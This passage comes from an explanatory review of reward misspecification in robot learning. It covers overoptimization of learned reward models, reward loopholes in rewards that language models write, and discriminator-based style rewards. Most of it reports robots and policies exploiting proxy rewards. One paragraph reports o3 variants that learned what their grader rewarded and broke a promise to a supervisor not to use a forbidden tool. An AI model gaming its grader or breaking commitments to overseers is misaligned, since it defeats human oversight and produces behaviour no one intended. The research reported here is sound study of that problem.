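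A similar confusion affects the large pretrained reward models that robotics researchers now use to score a robot from camera images and a written instruction. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used scores from one such model, Robometer, to train a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17%, but the rate of failures in which the arm opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points from 14%. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

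Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but most of the failures were easy to recognise because hardly anything moved. It scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. Training makes an outcome more common if it scores higher than the attempts it replaces, so opening the wrong drawer became more common along with opening the right one. On a physical arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% to 24% of trials.

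Counting successes has this problem too, because a designer who tracked only correctly opened drawers would have seen steady improvement. Luo and colleagues fixed the reward without new labels. They re-rendered each attempt with the objects not named in the instruction back in their starting positions, and scored those images instead. Success then rose by 14.1 points, and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9 points.

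### Too much optimisation

An agent can usefully optimise even a fairly good reward model only up to a point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured that limit in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on 90% of them. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model and tracked its score from the gold model.

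The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by

d = √KL

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and original policies. One way to optimise is *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. Its gold score followed

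R = d × (α − β × d)

and with reinforcement learning the curve was

R = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α is the benefit of moving towards higher predicted reward, and β measures how quickly the model's errors reduce that benefit. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α ÷ β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

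The table works through the best-of-n formula with arbitrary values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000, so the evidence for it goes beyond the data used to choose it. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A penalty on KL had much the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. Larger language models gained less from optimisation but reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL distance. In Pan and colleagues' experiments,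 by contrast, larger networks often exploited their proxies more.

The gold model stood in for people, so these curves leave out every case in which the rater is wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits language models trained on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the number of comparisons, which is the number a robot's trainer would most like to choose in advance.

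Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured the effect in simulated robots that planned instead of learning. At each step, a program tried 256 variations on the next 20 actions of a policy copied from recordings. A reward model scored the variations, and the robot carried out the first action of their weighted average. Harder search gave more weight to the highest-scoring variations. For the Half-Cheetah and Hopper, the reward model was trained on 2,000 crowdsourced human comparisons.

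| Robot | Source of the score | True return, gentle search | True return, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | Human comparisons | 480 | 262 |
| Half-Cheetah | True reward | 884 | 980 |
| Hopper | Human comparisons | 468 | 356 |
| Hopper | True reward | 575 | 396 |

On the Half-Cheetah, the copied policy earned 412 without any search, and the return rose above that with light search but fell below it with hard search. Planning with the true reward improved under harder search, which suggests that the learned reward caused the drop. The Hopper result is much less convincing, because the return also fell with the true reward, and by more. The Hopper planner looks only 20 steps ahead, or 0.16 seconds, which is too short to predict many falls.

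The clearest failure came in a task where a robot arm had to open a drawer. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of clips without knowing their scores, and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs that weren't ties. With the gentlest search, the arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs. With hard search it never did, although the copied policy succeeded in all ten runs. Accurate comparisons of the recorded clips had not made the model accurate on the plans that the search produced.

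Bakshi and Bose prove that a planner can guarantee an improvement only if the learned and true returns are positively correlated across the plans it is considering. Accuracy on held-out clips doesn't establish this correlation. Their cautious search rule, based on 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own proposals, kept 86–94% of the copied policy's return on two arm tasks. It was the safest method they tried, but on those tasks it was worse than not searching. Averaging several reward models, the remedy studied in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), helped in some cases and hurt in others, while labelling the planner's own movements helped most.

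In current language models, reward and intended behaviour can also diverge because a model can learn what its grader rewards and act on that knowledge. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained copies on invented documents, some describing a grader that rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others describing the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that would help it finish a coding task. According to the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a late version broke its promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded completion, and 9% after training on those in which it rewarded honesty.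 An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time. Across coding tests, the tendency to follow the grader generally grew during training, though the evidence was mixed on some of them. The grader in the documents was an automatic code checker, so these results concern proxies in general and not just models of human approval.

### Finding and repairing the fault

Faults are easier to find before training in a hand-written reward than in a learned one. Anyone who can read OpenAI's six-line backflip formula can see that it has no term for landing, but a reward network has no comparable formula to read. Tien and colleagues traced the spinning arm to its cause by calculating how the predicted reward changed with each input, but they did this after the agent had already learned to spin its arm. Prediction accuracy is a poor substitute for reading the reward. In their tests with imperfect raters,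 some models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse agents than models with 98.5%.

When a robot learns to do something visibly wrong, a learned reward is often easier to repair than a hand-coded one. Bora had to work out why a humanoid drifted before writing a penalty to stop it, whereas a rater can choose the clip in which the robot stands still without knowing the cause. This fails if raters can't see the fault or the reward model can't learn the distinction. The itch-scratching robot improved greatly only after Tien and colleagues gave its reward model an extra input that recorded whether a proper scratch had occurred, so they still had to code part of the task by hand.

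Comparisons are also a clumsy way to correct the size of a reward, which in a formula means changing one number. A rater who prefers a clip worth 11 points to one worth 10 would give the same answer if the better clip were worth 100. In the Atari game Seaquest, the comparisons did not show how much more rescuing a full group of divers was worth than shooting enemies.

For the backflip, comparisons took less than an hour of human time, while writing the formula took two hours. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers for an Atari game would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. But a designer can reuse a formula on the next agent for free, though any faults carry over. Reusing a frozen reward model carries the risk that Ibarz and colleagues found, so the next agent may also need a human rater.

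## Rewards written by language models and motions copied from people

Besides writing rewards by hand and learning them from human answers, researchers have had language models write the formula and have rewarded robots for moving like a recording of a person. Both methods still rely on a proxy, though the proxy isn't always the reward that the robot trains on.

### Searching for a formula with a task score

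*Human-level Reward Design via Coding Large Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes Eureka, a program that uses the language model GPT-4 to write reward functions and improve them by trial and error in rounds of four steps.

1. GPT-4 reads a short description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each one.
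3. A separate program gives each policy a task score. For tasks with two robot hands, this is a yes-or-no test of success.
4. GPT-4 receives the code of the best-scoring reward, along with a record of how each term changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

Eureka tries 16 reward functions in each of five rounds and repeats the whole search five times, for a total of 400 per task. A record of each reward term's values helps GPT-4 work out what to change. Without this record, the average score on one set of tasks fell by 28.6%.

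If A(R) is the policy that training produces from reward R, and F is the task score, Eureka looks for the R that maximises

F(A(R))

F can be sparse because the generated reward guides the robot's learning. But the search selects rewards by their F scores, so F is now the proxy for the intended behaviour. If F doesn't measure gait, the search can select a reward that produces an ugly gait.

On 24 of 29 tasks (83%), Eureka's rewards matched or beat those of the experts who designed the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The training settings were chosen to suit the experts' rewards, which makes the result more impressive. However, Eureka selected its rewards using the same scores that decided the comparison, so the result doesn't show whether those scores described the tasks well.

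In a separate test on a running humanoid, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic record of the reward terms with written comments from a person who watched the robot. Twenty people unfamiliar with the project then compared a video of the resulting robot with a video of one trained with Eureka's best automatic reward.

| Source of feedback | Forward speed | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|
| Task score and reward terms | 7.53 | 5 of 20 |
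| A person's comments | 5.58 | 15 of 20 |

Fifteen of the 20 viewers preferred the more stable robot, although it was 26% slower. The 95% Wilson interval for that share is 53–89%, so the preference is probably real, but each viewer saw only one video of each robot. Another pair of training runs might have given a different result.

### Loopholes in generated code

A language model can write a good reward for a backflip. In *TEXT2REWARD*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for Hopper rewards without showing it any examples. They watched 100 rollouts of each trained policy and counted 100 successful backflips and 99 successful front flips. These counts are much better evidence of reliability than the best rollouts in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, although the researchers judged their own robot's flips. They also suggest that not every reward formula has the hand-coded backflip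 reward's problem.

Generated code can still contain ordinary mistakes. One reward that Xie and colleagues print is for a robot arm that has to open a cabinet door. At each step the arm earns

−0.4 × (distance to handle) + 0.4 × (door angle − target angle) − 0.2 × (size of action) + still

where "still" is 1 whenever the door isn't moving. GPT-4 presumably meant this term to make the arm hold the door steady after opening it, but it also rewards the arm for never opening it.

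Suppose the target is 1 radian away and the gripper is already at the handle. Ignoring the action penalty, the arm earns 0.6 points a step by leaving the door closed. If opening the door takes 50 steps, the arm averages about −0.2 points a step while the door moves, and falls 40 points behind what it would have earned by doing nothing. Once the door is open and still, the arm earns 1 point a step, so it needs another 100 steps to catch up. In an episode shorter than about 150 steps, it would earn more by leaving the door closed.

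The expert's reward for the same task avoids this problem by penalising movement only after the door has reached its target. But Xie and colleagues list the cabinet door among the tasks on which generated rewards did better than the expert's. If they trained on this version of the code, the flaw evidently didn't prevent success.

A vague instruction can lead to behaviour the user didn't want even if the code is correct. Xie and colleagues asked for a reward that would make the Ant lie down but didn't specify which way up. After watching the result, the user asked for the other orientation, and GPT-4 wrote a reward that produced it.

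### People choosing between formulas

*ICPL* guides the search with a person's choices instead of a task score. In each round, GPT-4 writes six reward functions, and the person watches a video of a robot trained with each one and picks the best and the worst. GPT-4 then receives the code for both and writes six more. Five rounds require the equivalent of 49 pairwise comparisons.

This is how the volunteer taught a humanoid the two-legged jump that 17 of 20 viewers preferred. The robot the volunteer chose in the first round never left the ground, so selecting by height would probably have ruled it out. The researchers don't report a full search guided by height alone, so this comparison is partly a prediction.

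On tasks with a known score, the researchers also tried a scripted teacher that always chose the highest-scoring policy. The best Ant scored 12.0 with 49 comparisons, while PEBBLE scored 8.5 with 15,000. *ICPL* saves human time, but each of its comparisons involves fully trained robots, while PEBBLE compares short clips from a single training run. The person also has to wait several hours between rounds.

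When real people made the choices, the Ant scored 11.1 and the Humanoid 8.4, compared with 9.4 and 8.3 without any feedback. People's choices helped the Ant but made little difference to the Humanoid's score, though they might have improved its gait in ways the score doesn't measure.

### A model that watches the robot

A language model that can read images could also take over watching the trained policies. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) built such a system, RDA, using GPT-5 and described it in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*. RDA divides an instruction into subtasks, writes several rewards, and trains a policy on each. GPT-5 then examines images from three rollouts of each policy and scores every subtask as 0, 0.5 or 1, with a written explanation. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score and revises it to fix the faults GPT-5 described.

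The instructions for GPT-5 include an invented example of a humanoid that keeps earning its speed reward after dropping into a crawl. It gets only half marks for walking to a package. Similarly, in a real run, a humanoid that was supposed to push a package with both hands crouched and leaned its torso against it instead. Early in the search, it delivered the package every time, but its *alignment*, a measure of how closely its behaviour followed the instruction, was only 0.30.

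GPT-5 identified the weak hand contact and changed the code. The new version multiplied the rewards for moving the box by

min(left hand, right hand)

where each number runs from 0 to 1 and is meant to measure one hand's contact. A humanoid with one hand far from the box now earned almost nothing for progress. By the end of the search, alignment had risen to 0.68. Eureka's reward reached 0.28 on this task, and its humanoid threw the package.

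The table shows average results on 12 tabletop robot-arm tasks and four humanoid tasks. Both measures are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source of reward | Tabletop success | Tabletop alignment | Humanoid success | Humanoid alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's designers | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | Slightly above 0.42 | 0.47 |
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

On the humanoid tasks, Eureka succeeded slightly more often than RDA but followed the instructions less closely. Most of this difference in alignment seems to come from RDA's step of looking at the rollouts. In a test on two tasks, adding this step to Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82, and then dividing the task into subtasks added only 0.02.

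The proxy is now GPT-5's assessment of the rollouts. Lee and colleagues used an older model, GPT-4.1, for the final alignment scores to reduce the risk of bias, but two models from the same company may miss the same problems. A panel of people would have been a stronger check. The scale is also unclear. The paper describes dividing marks from 1 to 5 by five, which can't give less than 0.2, yet it reports an alignment of 0.08 for the designers' reward on the package task.

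The revised package code may also have a loophole. It calculates contact from each hand's position, not from force. The main factor is exp(−5d), where d is the distance in metres from the centre of the box's rear face. A hand held five centimetres behind that point scores about 0.77 without touching the box, so the humanoid could push with its torso and still score well by keeping both hands close. No one has reported this happening. But the judge, GPT-5, reads the reward terms' values as well as the images, so a misleading contact score could also distort its judgement.

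### Rankings without pictures

In Chen and colleagues' MAPL, the language model that evaluates the four-legged robot receives only numerical data, with six snapshots from each of two movements.

Asking the language model about speed, stability and smoothness separately produced more reliable answers. When asked for an overall verdict in one prompt, it agreed with an expert's reward on 63% of pairs. When asked about each quality in a separate prompt, with several repeated queries, it agreed with the matching parts of that reward 88% of the time for speed, 76% for stability and 98% for smoothness.

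A neural network learns to predict these rankings and gives each state s a score:

σ(s) = 1.5 × speed + 1.0 × stability + 0.1 × smoothness

On stairs and obstacles, the weight for smoothness rises to 0.25. The robot's reward is the change in this score from one step to the next, σ(s_t) − σ(s_t₋₁), which resembles the potential-based shaping of Ng and colleagues. However, MAPL has no other reward for it to supplement. With a discount factor γ and no end to the episode, the return is

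(1 − γ) × [σ(s₁) + γσ(s₂) + γ²σ(s₃) + …] − σ(s₀)

The robot can't change σ(s₀), so the best policy is the same as if σ itself were the reward. Using the change in score therefore doesn't correct a bad score, but Chen and colleagues found that it made training faster and gave better final results.

The proxy here is a set of written criteria and their weights. These are easier to write than the expert's ten-term formula, but they still include a good deal of engineering detail. For example, the stability prompt gives a target body height of 0.34 metres, and the speed prompt describes which diagonal pairs of feet should touch the ground together. Chen and colleagues tested the robots mainly on how well they followed speed commands, so the results are weaker evidence of whether a person would like the gait.

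### Rewarding movement that resembles a recording

People can show a robot how to move without describing the movement in words or code. Gandhi and colleagues did this with a recorded backflip and a person's ratings of how similar the robot's movement was to it. *Adversarial motion priors* (AMP), which Peng and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces the rater with a neural network and doesn't require the robot to match the recording's timing.

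A network called a *discriminator* learns to distinguish short pieces of recorded motion from the robot's own movements. The robot earns a *style reward* when its movement resembles the recordings, and a separate task reward for a goal such as reaching a commanded speed. As the robot improves, the discriminator has to find subtler differences.

In Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *PDM*, the style reward is based on an estimate of

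z = log (frequency in the reference motion ÷ frequency in the robot's motion)

If a movement makes up 2% of the reference motion and 1% of the robot's, z is about +0.7, so the robot gains by doing it more. If the robot spends 10% of its time in a posture that makes up only 0.1% of the reference, z is about −4.6. When the robot's motion matches the reference, z is zero everywhere.

Adapting a person's movements to a robot's body often leaves errors in the recording, such as feet that slide or sink into the ground. The discriminator can learn to recognise the recording by these errors and give the robot a low score however well it moves. The style reward then no longer provides useful guidance. Tien and colleagues' reward models failed for a related reason.

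PDM addresses this by training two policies together. One copies the recording frame by frame in the simulator, where its movements must obey the simulated physics. The other learns the task, and the discriminator compares its movements with those of the first policy instead of the recording. Both policies include some random variation, which makes it harder for the discriminator to tell them apart by trivial details.

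Since the style reward covers how the body should move, the task reward for a forward flip has only two terms:

5 × exp(−2 × (pitch error)²) + 2.5 × (1 for landing feet first)

The pitch error is the difference, in radians, between the torso's angle and a target that turns through a full circle during the flip. If the target has turned 1.5 radians and the robot hasn't moved, the first term falls to about 1% of its maximum. Unlike the hand-coded backflip reward, this formula measures both how far the robot has turned and how it lands. Zhang and colleagues' full reward also penalises large torques and sudden changes of action, among other things.

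A policy trained with this reward performed the flip on a real humanoid robot 1.5 metres tall. AMP didn't complete the flip in simulation, even with much longer training. On a task of getting up from the floor, which rewarded an upright trunk and steady standing, the AMP policy got stuck with its body bent and its head propped on the ground. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may have happened because the recording contained errors or because the policy exploited the task reward.

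PDM's advantage was smaller when the aim was simply to copy a movement: it followed the recording more closely than AMP on seven of 12 clips. The paper shows the real robot flipping in a series of photographs but doesn't report how often the flip succeeds.

The discriminator's score is also a proxy, and a robot can score well without doing the task. In one test, Zhang and colleagues trained the copying policy only to resemble the other policy, with no reward for following the recording. Both policies failed, but the copying policy's matching reward stayed at about 0.69 (log 2), the same as in successful runs. The copying policy earns this value when the discriminator can't tell the two policies apart, which can happen even when both are doing the wrong thing.

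Copying also requires a suitable recording. Zhang and colleagues took most of theirs from an existing motion-capture collection, trimmed them by hand, and recorded the rest. With a recording of a climb onto a 40-centimetre box, the robot also learned to climb one 56 centimetres high. During flip training, however, the policy sometimes copied only part of the recording, leaving out important moments or just moving forward. A new kind of movement requires a new recording, and a person's movements are a poor guide for a robot with a very different body, such as the one-legged Hopper.

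### What people still have to do

Each method moves the designer's work to a different place.

| Method | What the robot trains on | What a person still provides |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Generated formula | A task score, or written comments on the behaviour |
| *ICPL* | Generated formula | Choices between videos |
| RDA | Generated formula | A detailed instruction and a check on the model's judgement |
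| MAPL | Reward model trained on a language model's rankings | Criteria and their weights |
| PDM | Task reward, style reward and penalties | Recordings and a short task reward |

Watching the final video helps with all of them, but it can't replace measurement. *ICPL* left a four-legged walking task out of its human trials because people couldn't tell from the videos whether the robot was following its speed commands. A program can check that easily, though rejecting the leg-lift jump required a viewer.
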